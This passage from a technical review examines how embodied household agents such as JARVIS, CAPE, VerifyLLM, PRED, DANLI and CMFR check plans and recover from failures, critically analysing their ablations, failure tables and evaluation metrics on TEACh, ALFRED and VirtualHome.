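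In the table's TfD results, replacing BART's entire plan with the correct one left unseen success at 1.8% and raised goal-condition success only from 3.1% to 4.0%. Even a flawless task-level check would therefore have added almost nothing, because the executor could rarely finish a long plan with the map it had. A TfD session involves as much work as about three and a half EDH episodes, and one lost object can make the whole session fail. When the agent could teleport, BART's same imperfect plans succeeded 10.2% of the time.

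Better plans could help more on EDH, since true sub-goals nearly doubled the success rate. However, no planner could achieve some of that increase. *Don't Copy the Teacher* found that about 36% of the human demonstrations in unseen rooms contain changes that don't correspond to anything in the dialogue, such as switching the coffee machine off afterwards, and EDH scoring can count these as required. The true sub-goals come from the person's own actions, so they include these changes, which BART couldn't infer from the dialogue even with common sense.

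The run without the Goal Transformer comes closest to testing the action-level rules, but it is hard to interpret. In that run, the agent explored random places whenever its target was missing from the map. It succeeded about as often as the full system in unseen EDH rooms (15.7% against 15.8%) and more often in seen ones (17.3% against 15.1%). The learned policy did shorten the routes, with a path-weighted score of 2.6% against 1.6% in unseen rooms. Perhaps the policy contributes little to success, in which case correcting its moves can't contribute much either. Or perhaps the policy would get stuck against walls without the replacement rule, and the rule brings it back up to the level of random exploration. Removing the rule and keeping the policy would show which explanation is right.

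### Which actions failed

Zheng and colleagues also sampled 50 failed episodes from each split, seen and unseen, and sorted the failed actions by cause. These are shares of all failed actions, in percent:

| Reason the action failed | EDH | TfD |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked when moving | 40.8 | 40.7 |
| Object not found at the location, or impossible to pick up | 21.5 | 19.4 |
| Invalid position for placing the held object | 9.4 | 7.9 |
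| Too far away to interact | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| Placing with nothing held | 6.2 | 11.3 |
| Collision when rotating | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Hand occupied when picking up | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| No knife in hand when cutting | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| All other reasons | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Most of these failures are perception errors. Zheng and colleagues trace the blocked movements mainly to bad depth estimates, which put obstacles in the wrong place on the map. The action-level rules use the same map as the path planner, so they can't catch these errors in advance. The counts don't separate planned movements from the Goal Transformer's exploratory ones, so they don't show how many collisions a test against the map would have prevented.

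JARVIS's results on Two-Agent Task Completion also suggest that perception limits performance. In this task, the Commander program can pass on information from the simulator. JARVIS completed 16.4% of unseen sessions when given the target's true location and its true outline in the image, 5.6% with only the location, and 1.2% with neither. The rules were the same in all three settings.

The task-level rules directly target three of the errors in the failure table: picking up an object with a full hand, cutting without a knife, and placing with nothing held. Together these make up about 12.5% of failed actions in EDH and 14.6% in TfD. They still occur because the check treats every pickup as successful, and the pixel test can miss one that failed. If a failed knife pickup is counted as a success, the agent tries to cut with an empty hand and later tries to put the knife down, which produces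 failures in two rows of the table.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake, overlooking a successful pickup and reaching for the object again with its hand full. In EDH, the check's assumption that the hand starts empty may add to these full-hand failures. They are twice as common in EDH as in TfD, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

The low rate of some errors is just as hard to credit to the rules. Trying to open or close an object that doesn't open accounts for 0.2% of failed actions in EDH and 0.4% in TfD. Because Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the check changed a plan, we can't tell whether it deleted many such steps or BART rarely wrote them.

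### Failed actions and failed tasks

The TfD percentages are shares of failed actions, not of failed tasks. They all match whole numbers out of 1,372 actions, which suggests that Zheng and colleagues pooled the failures from every sampled episode. An agent that bumps into the same table twenty times then counts twenty times as much as one that fails a single Slice, though the failed Slice may be why the second agent failed its task. The three hand-related errors make up 200 of the 1,372, and many of them could come from a modest number of episodes with repeated attempts.

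Across the whole validation set, failed actions are only loosely connected to failed sessions. Only 4% of EDH sessions had no failed action, yet about 15% succeeded, so at least 11% succeeded despite one or more failed actions. In TfD, 17% of sessions had no failed action but under 2% succeeded, so at least 15% failed even though the simulator rejected no actions. The paper's text states that every failed task included an action failure, but its own table contradicts this. In the TfD sessions that failed without a rejected action, the agent may have carried out the wrong plan or wandered without finding its target, and a rule about preconditions would not catch either problem.

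The limit of 30 failures ended 17% of EDH sessions but only 3% of TfD sessions. Blocking impossible actions to stay under that limit could therefore have rescued very few TfD sessions.

### Experiments that would isolate the rules

In *Open-Ended Instructable Embodied Agents with Memory-Augmented Large Language Models*, Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested their agent, HELPER, with and without its precondition checks, the kind of ablation that JARVIS lacks. HELPER uses GPT-4 to turn the conversation into a short program. Before each step runs, hand-written code tests its preconditions, such as whether the agent is holding a knife, and adjusts the plan if one is not met. HELPER completed 13.7% of unseen TfD sessions with these checks and 11.6% without them.

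That is a difference of about 13 sessions out of 612. If the two runs were independent samples, it would be only slightly more than one standard error, so chance could explain it. Both runs used the same sessions, which makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive, but it is still weak evidence for a two-point gain. Giving HELPER true depth and true object outlines raised success much more, to 22.6%. The two-point result also doesn't transfer directly to JARVIS, because HELPER tests each precondition just before acting, when it can take account of what has happened so far.

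Zhang and colleagues tested a mechanism closer to JARVIS's reactions to failed moves. Their agent makes a new plan when an action fails, and disabling this replanning lowered its success rate on the unseen EDH split from 17.3% to 14.9%.

For JARVIS, the basic experiment needs four runs: both rule sets on, only the task-level rules, only the action-level rules, and neither. BART, the vision models, the Goal Transformer and the path planner would stay the same, and every run would use the same episodes. Four runs are better than three because the rule sets can interact. For example, an inserted trip to fetch a knife makes the agent travel farther, which gives it more chances to hit a table.

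"Off" needs a careful definition at the action level, because rules and ordinary control overlap there. The agent still needs the distance test to determine when to stop walking and reach for the mug. A reasonable version would keep the path planner and the distance and visibility tests, and remove the collision record, the random replacement of repeated moves, and the rule that discards false detections.

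Two of the existing runs would make good starting points for testing the rules. With BART's sub-goals and teleportation, execution errors no longer hide the effect of a better plan, and the agent succeeds in about 62 unseen TfD sessions instead of 11. Switching off the task-level rules there would show what they add to the plans. With true sub-goals and JARVIS's own vision, the agent has a correct plan but a wrong map, which is the problem the action-level rules are meant to address. Switching those rules off in EDH, where this version succeeds 30.5% of the time, would show how much they help.

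Success rates alone would still not separate the check's repairs from its false alarms. To tell them apart, the experimenters would have to record every change the check makes, then reset the simulator to the same state and run the original step. A change is a repair if the original step fails and the replacement works, and a false alarm if the original step works. Another run could give the agent the simulator's success signal instead of the pixel test. If misjudged pickups and placements cause the hand-related errors, most of those 200 failed actions should disappear.

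## CAPE and VerifyLLM: language models that correct plans

JARVIS has one fixed repair for each rule. A language model can instead propose a repair that suits the task and the room, including repairs that nobody listed in advance. CAPE and VerifyLLM both use a language model this way on chores from VirtualHome. CAPE is an action-level check on skill-sized steps such as "walk to fridge". When a precondition fails, the simulator reports which one and the model proposes a new step. VerifyLLM is a task-level check that edits the whole plan before the agent moves, with no report from the simulator.

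### CAPE: a new step after a failed precondition

*Planning with Large Language Models via Corrective Re-prompting* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method by adding error messages to the planner of Huang and colleagues. That planner replaces each step GPT-3 writes with the closest action that VirtualHome accepts. Its prompt includes one example plan, taken from the most similar of 204 other tasks.

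Raman and colleagues' program then tests the step's preconditions against the state of the room. If the step passes, it joins the plan and the model writes the next one. If it fails, the program turns the error into a short sentence, adds "A correct step would be to", and lets the model finish the line. They compared three versions of the error sentence:

- The task failed.
- I cannot do this action with this object.
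- I cannot do this action with this object, because of this reason.

Only the version that includes a reason needs a list of preconditions and a way to test each one. A robot that can only detect that its gripper has closed on nothing could use the other two versions.

Here is how the version with reasons handled "put away groceries":

| Step the model proposed | Result | Message to the model |
|---|---|---|
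| Walk to kitchen, walk to fridge, open fridge | All three run | None |
| Put groceries in fridge | Fails | I don't have the food |
| Walk to groceries, grab groceries | Both run | None |
| Put groceries in folder | Fails | Putting things in a folder is not allowed |
| Walk to pantry, put groceries on pantry | Both run | None |

The first repair is better than JARVIS's, which would delete a Place step when the hand is empty. CAPE's model instead inferred that the agent had to get the groceries. The "folder" is presumably an error in matching the model's words to an accepted action. The finished plan also leaves the fridge open, which no precondition forbids.

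A repair can also remove an error without completing the task. For "prepare pot of boiling water", the model switched on the stove and then tried to put a pot on it without holding one. After the error message, it proposed "find pot", and the plan ended there, with the stove on and no pot on it.

### CAPE's results

These are the 2022 results on 88 tasks in 7 scenes. The first two columns of figures are percentages.

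| Method | Plans that run | Correct as far as they run | Corrections per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (Huang and colleagues) | 78.4 | 36.1 | None |
| Re-sampling | 96.6 | 28.7 | 4.08 |
| Model told only that the task failed | 96.3 | 30.1 | 0.50 |
| Model told which action failed | 96.5 | 30.4 | 0.53 |
| Model told the reason | 98.9 | 41.8 | 0.29 |

Four human raters judged correctness by reading the steps. Re-sampling tries accepted actions in ranked order, without sending the model a message, until one runs or none are left. This made nearly every plan executable but lowered the share of correct plans by seven points, because an action that can run may be irrelevant to the task.

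The two vaguer messages also did worse than making no correction. Only the message that gave a reason did better, by less than six points. When the raters ignored whether a plan could run, they preferred the uncorrected plans, 46.1% to 41.8%.

The advantage of giving a reason nearly disappeared in the expanded paper, *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022). The new test used 100 tasks, the same number of scenes and five crowdworkers per plan. The crowdworkers rated uncorrected plans correct 38.2% of the time, which rose to 41.1% with the bare failure message and 42.6% with the full reason. These percentages match whole numbers out of 270 ratings, so the difference between the two messages is about four ratings.

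Two other changes helped more. One was to show the model three examples of errors with their corrections, which raised the score from 42.6% to 47.0%. The other was a new formula for matching the model's words to an accepted action. The original formula added two scores, C + βP, where C is the similarity between the written step and the accepted action, P is the average log probability the model gives its own words, and β is a weight. One very good score could therefore hide a bad one. The new formula multiplies them:

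S = (C + 1)/2 × e^P

Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so a candidate has to do reasonably well on each. This scoring alone raised correctness from 42.6% to 48.5%, and combining it with the three examples raised correctness to 49.6%.

Error counts give better evidence that explaining the failure helps the model get past it, even though raters saw little difference in the resulting plans. Raman and colleagues call an error resolved if the plan gets past the failed step before the next error occurs. The model resolved 26% of errors with the bare message, 42% with the reason, and 64% with the reason and three examples. Re-sampling resolved 4%.

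The hardest group of errors covers full hands, closed doors, surfaces with no space left and objects inside closed containers. JARVIS has no rule for the last of these. VirtualHome's error message indicates that the object is inside something closed but doesn't name the container, so the model has to guess. Even the version with reasons and examples resolved only about 36 errors in this group and left about 52.

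The expanded paper also tested SayCan, an earlier planner that multiplies the language model's probability for each available action by an estimate of whether the action can run, then picks the action with the highest product. Raman and colleagues gave SayCan perfect estimates, so all its plans ran, but only 28.9% were correct. They explain that the estimates limit SayCan to actions that can run, but the most likely of these is often not the one that removes the obstacle. For example, an agent that is sitting down may need to stand up, but "stand up" may rank below a dozen other actions. They tested a reduced version of SayCan that scored at most 1,500 of the more than 50,000 possible actions at each step.

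In tests on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, CAPE's best version scored 50% and SayCan scored 28% across six tasks in two rooms. The sample is too small to say much about the size of the gain.

The GPT-3 models in these tests are long out of date, but the approach also works with a stronger model. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to three retries with error messages, in a run that appears to use their VirtualHome tasks. Task success rose from 65.2% to 77.4%, and the share of plans that failed because of a missing step fell from 25.3% to 14.1%. Unlike CAPE's messages, theirs also listed any goals the plan had left unmet. CAPE therefore doesn't correct a plan that runs without errors but produces the wrong result.

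Feedback during execution also helps with failures that no inspection of the plan could predict. Li and colleagues made each action in BEHAVIOR fail at random 10% of the time. Without replanning, GPT-4o reached the goal in 15% of tasks, and with it, 55%. (Every figure in that experiment is a multiple of five, so it may have used as few as 20 tasks.)

CAPE's check uses the true state of every object in the VirtualHome simulator, so it never rejects a step that would have worked, and the false-alarm rate in the break-even calculation is zero. This is hard to reproduce outside a simulator, because a robot that judges from camera images whether preconditions hold would sometimes be wrong.

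### VerifyLLM: editing the plan in advance

Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, check a plan that another model has already written. Their program first has a language model translate the task into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. F(x) means that x happens at some point, G(x) that x always holds, and x U y that x holds until y happens. For "heat water, add tea, serve", the translation is

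φ = F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve)

This published formula requires all three events but does not specify their order, so an agent that served first and heated the water afterwards would satisfy it. The notation can express order. For instance, (¬serve) U heat_water means no serving until the water is hot.

VerifyLLM uses a software library to check that the formula is well formed, with up to three attempts to fix it, and then extracts the names of the events. Those names go into the prompt for the language model, which judges the plan. VerifyLLM does not test the plan against the formula mechanically, although a program could do so.

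The model goes through the plan one step at a time. For each step, the prompt contains the task, the event names and up to five neighbouring steps on either side. The model decides whether to keep the step, move it, remove it or add a missing prerequisite. The program makes each change as it goes and repeats the whole pass until the plan stops changing. Its printed loop edits the list while reading it, as JARVIS's does, but here the next pass checks any step that the loop skips.

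Grigorev and colleagues illustrate this with a plan for making tea:

| Position | Original plan | Corrected plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check timer | Check timer |
| 2 | Heat water | Heat water |
| 3 | Prepare cup | Prepare cup |
| 4 | Pour tea | Add tea bag |
| 5 | Add sugar | Pour hot water |
| 6 | Stir tea | Add sugar |
| 7 | Pour tea | Stir tea |
| 8 | Serve | Serve |

They identify three problems: the second "pour tea" is redundant, nothing puts tea in the cup, and the tea has to go in before the water. The last is an odd example of an ordering error, because the original plan has no "add tea" step to misplace. The corrected plan also replaces "pour tea" with "pour hot water", which takes a removal and an addition because none of the four decisions is to rewrite a step.

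CAPE could not have fixed all of this. If the simulator lets the agent pour twice, no precondition fails, so the model gets no error message. VerifyLLM can flag a step that would run without error, but its judgment of such a step can be wrong.

### VerifyLLM's results on 71 instructions

Grigorev and colleagues tested the check on plans for 71 VirtualHome instructions. They compared each plan with a single reference plan and counted three kinds of difference. Missing actions are in the reference but not the plan, extra actions are in the plan but not the reference, and order errors are positions where the two differ. Similarity is the longest sequence of steps that both plans contain in the same order, divided by the length of the longer plan. These are averages per plan:

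| Method | Checking model | Similarity | Missing | Extra | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 0.072 | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| Adjacent pairs of steps | Llama, 1B | 0.066 | 10.38 | 11.40 | 19.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Llama, 1B | 0.071 | 10.38 | 9.35 | 16.80 |
| Simple window | Llama, 1B | 0.062 | 10.38 | 13.47 | 22.84 |
| VerifyLLM | Llama, 1B | 0.098 | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
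| VerifyLLM without the logic | Claude | 0.178 | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |
| VerifyLLM | Claude | 0.183 | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |

VerifyLLM's main result is a fall in order errors from 16.48 to 9.47 with Claude as the checker. A Llama model with only one billion parameters wrote the plans, so a much stronger model was correcting a very weak one. When the same Llama model did the checking, order errors fell only to 15.12 and missing actions rose to 11.18. Nobody ran the three simpler methods with Claude. They might have done as well as VerifyLLM, which would mean the gain came from Claude and not from the method.

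The temporal logic contributed little. Without it, Claude's order errors rose from 9.47 to 9.80 and extra actions fell slightly. A small effect is expected if only the event names reach the prompt, since those names mostly repeat the task description.

The order-error count is also a strange measure because it compares the plans position by position, so one extra step near the start puts everything after it out of place. Adding "walk to kitchen" to the front of an eight-step reference plan leaves the original steps in the right order but produces nine order errors, whereas an empty plan produces none. Eight of the errors arise because every position now differs (assuming no step repeats the one before it), and the ninth is for the surplus step.

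A plan can never have more order errors than steps, so the unchecked plans must average at least 16.5 steps. But they contain only about nine distinct actions that are not in the reference and, judging by the similarity score, perhaps one or two that are. The remaining steps are presumably repeats, which small language models often produce. Deleting repeats lowers the order errors but doesn't change the number of extra or missing actions, because those measures count each distinct action once. The results with Claude are close to this pattern, with seven fewer order errors, 0.8 fewer extra actions and 0.1 fewer missing ones.

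The simple window method's poor result could have the same cause in reverse. If the method mostly inserted steps into plans that were already too long, each insertion would add an order error, whether or not the step was sensible. About six insertions per plan would raise the count from 16.48 to 22.84.

A commonsense check most needs to fix missing actions, but VerifyLLM had almost no effect on them. The average fell from 10.28 to 10.17 per plan, or about eight recovered actions across all 71 plans. This count may leave out some successes, because Grigorev and colleagues only converted the actions to lower case and removed prepositions before comparing them. If a plan has "take cup" where the reference has "grab mug", it is counted as one missing action and one extra.

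### What a reference plan can and can't measure

Scoring plans this way is defensible. *HELP* (2025), which presents another household planner, avoids success rates because they mix the quality of a plan with simulator physics and failures of robot control. This mixing can be severe, as even a correct plan didn't raise JARVIS's success rate in the longer TEACh test.

*HELP* also says that an exact match with the reference would be equivalent to success if every action were carried out perfectly. The two would not be equivalent, because a plan that matches a working reference will work, but so will many plans that don't match it.

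In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, for example, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) gave two classical planners the task of taking a beer from the fridge, opening it and putting it on the table. A classical planner is a search program that works from exact definitions of what each action requires and changes. Both planners used the same seven actions, but one picked up the bottle opener before going to the fridge and the other picked it up after coming back. Both plans complete the task, but if the first is the reference, the second has five order errors and fails the exact-match test, even though it has no missing or extra actions.

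CAPE's results show the same problem in a real comparison. In the 2022 test, plans from the version with reasons were less similar to the reference than uncorrected plans were (21.5 against 24.7), but the raters judged them correct more often. In the expanded test, SayCan scored higher than the uncorrected planner on similarity but nine points lower on correctness. Raman and colleagues treat similarity as only a rough stand-in for human judgement, because people can do most chores in several ways.

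Running the plan in a symbolic simulator avoids both difficulties. The simulator tracks facts like "the fridge is open" and has no cameras or motors that could fail, and any plan that reaches the goal counts. *Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) scored two seven-billion-parameter models this way on 338 VirtualHome tasks. Its check takes five answers from the same model, throws out any that are malformed or use actions that don't exist, and picks the most common of the rest. Task success in writing action sequences rose from 14.4% to 32.6% for the weaker model, OpenPangu, but only from 32.5% to 35.7% for Qwen2.5. No stronger model was involved, so the gains must come from the check.

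Another option is to score the checker itself. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, had language models look for mistakes in 100 sessions that people had recorded for TEACh, and compared the answers with human annotations. They used plain-English instructions and no temporal logic. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker found, and precision is the share of its objections that were right:

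| Checker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Hand-written rules | 22% | 71% |

This is much more informative than a similarity score, because it separates the errors a checker misses from the false alarms it raises. (Precision is the share of objections that are correct, while the false-alarm rate in the break-even calculation is the share of correct steps that the checker objects to.) The language models found over three times as many errors as the rules did. But these were people's errors, such as picking up a remote control during a cooking task, and a checker might do better or worse on a learned policy's errors.

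o4-mini's recall rose as high as 90% when a second model revised the plan and o4-mini checked it again. In the pairing that reached 90%, its precision fell to 80%, so one in five of its flags was wrong.

In one false alarm, the goal was to set the dinner table, and the person picked up a plate, put it on the table and picked up a plate again. The checker marked the second pickup as redundant. The person had presumably picked up a second plate, but the log labels both objects "Plate" and the checker had no camera images. VerifyLLM also reads only text, so it could make the same mistake.

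### Turning a suggestion into a planner's goal

In CAPE and VerifyLLM, the language model writes the corrected steps itself and can introduce new errors. Bachner and Gamliel propose using the model to suggest what should be true and a classical planner to work out the steps.

In the beer task, both planners left the fridge open. The stated goal was an open beer on the table, and closing the door would have added a step without helping to reach it. When Bachner and Gamliel gave the task to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, its eight-step plan included closing the fridge after taking out the beer.

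They describe two ways to pass this on to the planner. One is a soft goal, which gives the planner a small reward if the fridge is closed at the end but lets it leave the fridge open if closing it would take too much effort. The other is a required sub-goal, which the program adds only when the agent has taken a beer out and the plan doesn't use the fridge again. Either way, the planner places the step and makes sure its preconditions hold. In a small trial with the soft goal, the planners returned the eight-step plan.

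Closing the fridge is common sense, but a test of preconditions can't detect that the step is missing, because an open fridge doesn't stop any later action. The usual scores would give no credit for adding it, because a simulator checks only the stated goal and a comparison with the seven-step reference would count it as an extra action.

The paper's main algorithm has weaker safeguards than this. As printed, it sends a finished plan to the language model to review and correct, then stores the corrected plan for reuse without passing it back through the planner. The system would then reuse a bad correction every time the same task came up.

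When the planner finds no solution, the algorithm prompts the language model to identify what is missing from the action definitions. Bachner and Gamliel tested this by deleting the action that starts a microwave, and the model correctly identified the gap and proposed an action to fill it. The robot's software still had the deleted action. If a robot has no way to press the microwave's start button, adding the action to the definitions gives the planner a solution that the robot can't carry out.

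The paper's abstract reports a higher success rate than a planner without the language model, but the paper supports this only with single worked cases like these and gives no success rates over a set of tasks.

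## PRED: revising a plan when the room differs from what was expected

A check that reads only the plan, as VerifyLLM does, cannot test whether the plan suits the room. For example, a mug may already be clean, or it may be on the table instead of in the cabinet. PRED, an agent for TEACh and ALFRED, records its plan's assumptions about each object and compares them with what the camera shows. When they differ, it uses GPT-4 to rewrite the remaining steps, ideally before the agent makes a mistake. Kim, Min and colleagues presented the system at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2024 and describe it in *Pre-emptive Action Revision by Environmental Feedback for Embodied Instruction Following Agents* (2025).

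### How PRED forms its expectations

A language model first reads the conversation and fills in a form that lists the objects involved, where each one starts, where it should end up, and whether it has to be clean. A program then combines the form with a plan that a language model wrote for that type of task. If the Commander says the mug is in the fridge, the program adds a step to open the fridge, which none of JARVIS's rules could do.

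PRED expects each goal to be unmet at the start. For example, it assumes that a mug that has to end up clean is dirty, and that a pillow that has to end up on the sofa is somewhere else. Plans built on these assumptions tend to include steps that turn out to be unnecessary, so many of the corrections delete a step.

Ordinary code detects the mismatches, using the object outlines, the map and close-up crops from the camera image. GPT-4 receives only text: general instructions, a hint about this kind of mismatch, the current plan, and one sentence describing the problem. For example, the problem might be that the microwave is running, and the hint is that a running microwave won't open. GPT-4 then returns the same plan with a step added at the front to switch the microwave off.

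The prompts leave GPT-4 little to decide. It is told to change only the start of the plan and copy the rest, and the hint can nearly give it the answer. A fixed edit for each kind of mismatch might work just as well. Kim and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't separate GPT-4's contribution from that of the code that detects the mismatch.

PRED's check changes the list of sub-goals, as a task-level check does. But it runs throughout the episode and uses current camera images, which gives it the main advantage of an action-level check.

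### Four kinds of mismatch

**The object is somewhere else.** Suppose the Commander has mentioned a mug in a cabinet, and the agent sees another mug on the way there. Because a mug is on the map before the agent reaches the cabinet, the plan is revised. GPT-4 deletes the steps for opening and closing the cabinet, and the agent picks up the mug it saw. This suits tasks in which any mug will do, but in a real home, a person who asks for the mug in the cabinet may want that one.

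From a distance, an agent can mistake a cup for a mug. PRED checks for this mistake only after the agent has picked the object up. The agent raises and lowers the object, and the vision model classifies it again in each new view. If any of these labels differs from the original one, GPT-4 adds steps to put the object back and pick up the target before the agent goes on to make coffee.

Kim and colleagues also tried this with a robot arm and some drinks cans. The cans looked almost identical from above, and the arm picked up the wrong one. It then viewed the can from the front, where the label was visible, and put it back.

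The rule can produce false alarms because a single disagreement rejects an object. If the vision model recognises a real mug in 90% of views, and its errors are independent, the mug passes two extra views only 81% of the time. A false alarm usually adds a few actions rather than making the whole task fail. The agent also can't use this check on an object it is about to slice, because its hand already holds the knife.

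**The object is already in the desired state.** To water a plant, the agent plans to pick up a bowl, fill it at the sink and pour. If the bowl already contains water, it can skip the sink. PRED identifies an object's state by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. It uses CLIP, a model that converts an image into a list of numbers, and chooses

i* = argmax cos(v, vᵢ)

where v is the list for the object in view, vᵢ is the list for the i-th labelled picture, and cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The object receives the label of picture i*. Designers can add a new state by adding pictures, with no retraining. The same comparison finds unexpected states that call for an extra step, such as the running microwave.

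An object's state can be hard to judge from an image. In unseen rooms, the classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained for their agent, DANLI, was right about whether an object was dirty 97% of the time, but about whether it was switched on only 75% of the time. A coffee machine that is on, for example, differs from one that is off only by a small light.

**The object is already in the desired place.** The task might be to put two remote controls on a table that already has one. An agent that ignores this may pick up the remote on the table, put it back, and count it as one of the two it had to move. It may then move the same remote again and finish its plan with only one on the table. PRED has GPT-4 insert a "Pass" step so that the agent leaves the first remote where it is.

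To decide what an object is resting on, PRED slightly enlarges the outlines of everything in the image and finds the one that overlaps most with the object's outline. This measures closeness in a 2D image, so a remote on a coffee table in front of a sofa could overlap mostly with the sofa, and PRED would then skip a remote it should move.

### Success with and without the checks

Kim and colleagues ran the ablation that JARVIS lacks. These are success rates in unseen rooms, in percent, with the change from full PRED in brackets:

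| Version | TfD | EDH | ALFRED, varied starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRED | 19.77 | 21.69 | 32.31 |
| No check for an object somewhere else | 17.65 (−2.12) | 20.67 (−1.02) | 29.63 (−2.68) |
| No check for a wrong object | 15.20 (−4.57) | 20.35 (−1.34) | 29.30 (−3.01) |
| No check of the object's state | 16.18 (−3.59) | 19.89 (−1.80) | 24.33 (−7.98) |
| No check of the object's place | 17.16 (−2.61) | 20.49 (−1.20) | 28.25 (−4.06) |
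| None of the four | 12.91 (−6.86) | 18.65 (−3.04) | 23.35 (−8.96) |

On TfD, PRED's four checks together add 42 successes in 612 sessions. If the runs were independent samples, that gain is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. HELPER's precondition checks added only about 13 successes. The evidence for some of PRED's individual checks is no stronger than that for HELPER's, since removing the check for an object being somewhere else also results in 13 fewer successes.

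The four individual drops on TfD add up to 12.9 points, but removing all four checks together gives a combined drop of only 6.9. One explanation is that many of the rescued sessions needed more than one check. If an agent has to put back a cup that looked like a mug and later skip a clean plate, the session fails when either check is missing, so it counts towards two of the individual drops but only once towards the combined drop. If so, the average rescued session needed nearly two of the four checks, and the EDH and ALFRED figures give similar averages.

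The extra looking around did not make the agent less efficient overall. The path-weighted success rate on TfD rose from 2.91% without the checks to 5.16% with them, and also rose on EDH and ALFRED.

The checks helped more on TfD than on EDH. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because TfD sessions involve more interactions with objects, which gives the checks more opportunities to help. Even without the checks, PRED completed 12.91% of TfD sessions, against 1.8% for JARVIS, so most of the improvement since 2022 came from other parts of the agent.

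### Why the ALFRED rooms had to change

In standard ALFRED, objects start in the same state every time a given task appears. If the task is to move a cleaned mug, every mug in the room starts dirty, so PRED's assumption that the mug is dirty is always right and checking the mug's state gives it no new information.

Kim and colleagues therefore varied the starting states so that some mugs, for example, were already clean. Success in unseen rooms fell from 41.79% to 24.00% for CAPEAM, an earlier agent from the same research group, and from 46.96% to 32.31% for PRED. With all four checks removed, PRED scored 23.35%, about the same as CAPEAM. This suggests the checks account for nearly all of PRED's lead in the altered rooms.

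Removing the state check alone lowered success almost as much as removing all four checks. This makes sense because the experimenters had altered exactly what that check detects. The nine-point gain is good evidence that PRED can handle such mismatches, but its size depends on how many the experimenters created, and a home might have more or fewer.

On standard ALFRED, PRED scores 46.96%, while CAPEAM scores 41.79% when run by Kim and colleagues and 43.69% as originally published. They report the ablations only for the varied rooms, so it is unclear how much of this smaller lead comes from the checks.

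Other test designers have begun to build in such surprises from the start. In Microsoft's *AsgardBench*, the mug that an agent has to wash may already be clean, or the sink may be full of other things. The benchmark is meant to separate agents that use what they see from agents that succeed because the room is predictable.

### DANLI: planning from desired states

DANLI, by Zhang and colleagues, deals with many of the same problems through planning. Its language model predicts a series of desired states, such as (Bread, isSliced), instead of actions. A classical planner then computes the actions, including any trip to fetch a knife. If the bread is already sliced, that sub-goal needs no actions.

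This only works if the planner has an accurate description of the room. DANLI records an identity, a 3D position and a set of physical states for every object it sees. It gives the agent's own actions priority over camera images when recording these states, so after the agent switches on a lamp, DANLI records the lamp as on, whatever the image classifier predicts.

A classical planner also can't use an object that isn't in its description. If a sub-goal needs a mug and the agent hasn't seen one, DANLI adds an imaginary mug marked "unobserved", and the plan begins with a search for it. Only 3.7% of sessions with such a search succeeded, against 17.3% of all sessions.

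When an action fails, DANLI follows a hand-written decision tree. For example, if it can't put a plate in the sink because the sink is full, it clears the sink first. Zhang and colleagues counted 2,708 problems during execution in 1,078 sessions. Many arose because DANLI had updated its picture of the room since making the plan, and planning again resolved about half of these. When an attempt to handle an object had no visible effect and a new plan didn't help, the remaining rules resolved only about 12% of cases.

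On EDH in unseen rooms, PRED succeeds more often than DANLI (21.69% against 16.98%), but DANLI takes shorter routes and has a higher path-weighted score (7.24% against 4.44%). Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons for the shorter routes. DANLI's map includes each object's height, so the agent doesn't have to look up and down to find an object it has already located. DANLI's designers also wrote specific recovery plans for many kinds of failure. On TfD, PRED scores higher on both measures.

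### CMFR: working out what to do after a failure

Conditional multi-stage failure recovery (CMFR) replaces DANLI's decision tree with a series of questions to a language model. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2025) tested it on TfD in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents*. The model receives the task, the plan, the failed sub-goal and a written list of relevant objects with their states and locations. Its prompts contain no worked examples or list of preconditions.

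| Stage | Question for the language model | Example of a useful answer | Success in seen rooms without this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Does the failed step matter? | Skip cleaning a mug that is already clean | 33.70% |
| Preconditions | Does something else have to happen first? | Empty the full sink | 32.04% |
| Workaround | Could other steps achieve the same result? | Use a different knife | 35.35% |
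| After the plan | The task has failed, so what is missing? | Clean the plate, which the plan forgot | 32.04% |

With all four stages and GPT-4o, the agent's success rate was 36.46% in seen rooms and 31.20% in unseen ones. Starting from the same plans but without recovery, it reached 24.86% and 22.05%. Recovery added about nine points in unseen rooms, slightly more than PRED gained from its four checks, though the two agents differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

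Nearly all of the gain depends on the questions about preconditions and about what is missing at the end. The agent completes eight fewer of the 181 seen sessions when either one is removed, but 19 fewer when both are, out of a total gain of 21. This suggests that each can partly make up for the loss of the other. For instance, if the agent never works out why a plate wouldn't fit in the sink, it may still notice at the end that the plate is dirty.

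The workaround stage contributed just two sessions. Some of its suggestions would make sense in a home but not in TEACh, such as making a salad with apples when there is no lettuce. Others were odd, like picking up a slice of potato with a spatula.

The final stage runs only if the agent has finished its plan and the task has not succeeded. A simulator can supply the task's status, but a household robot would have to judge for itself whether, for example, breakfast was ready. If it misjudged, it might stop too early or undo finished work.

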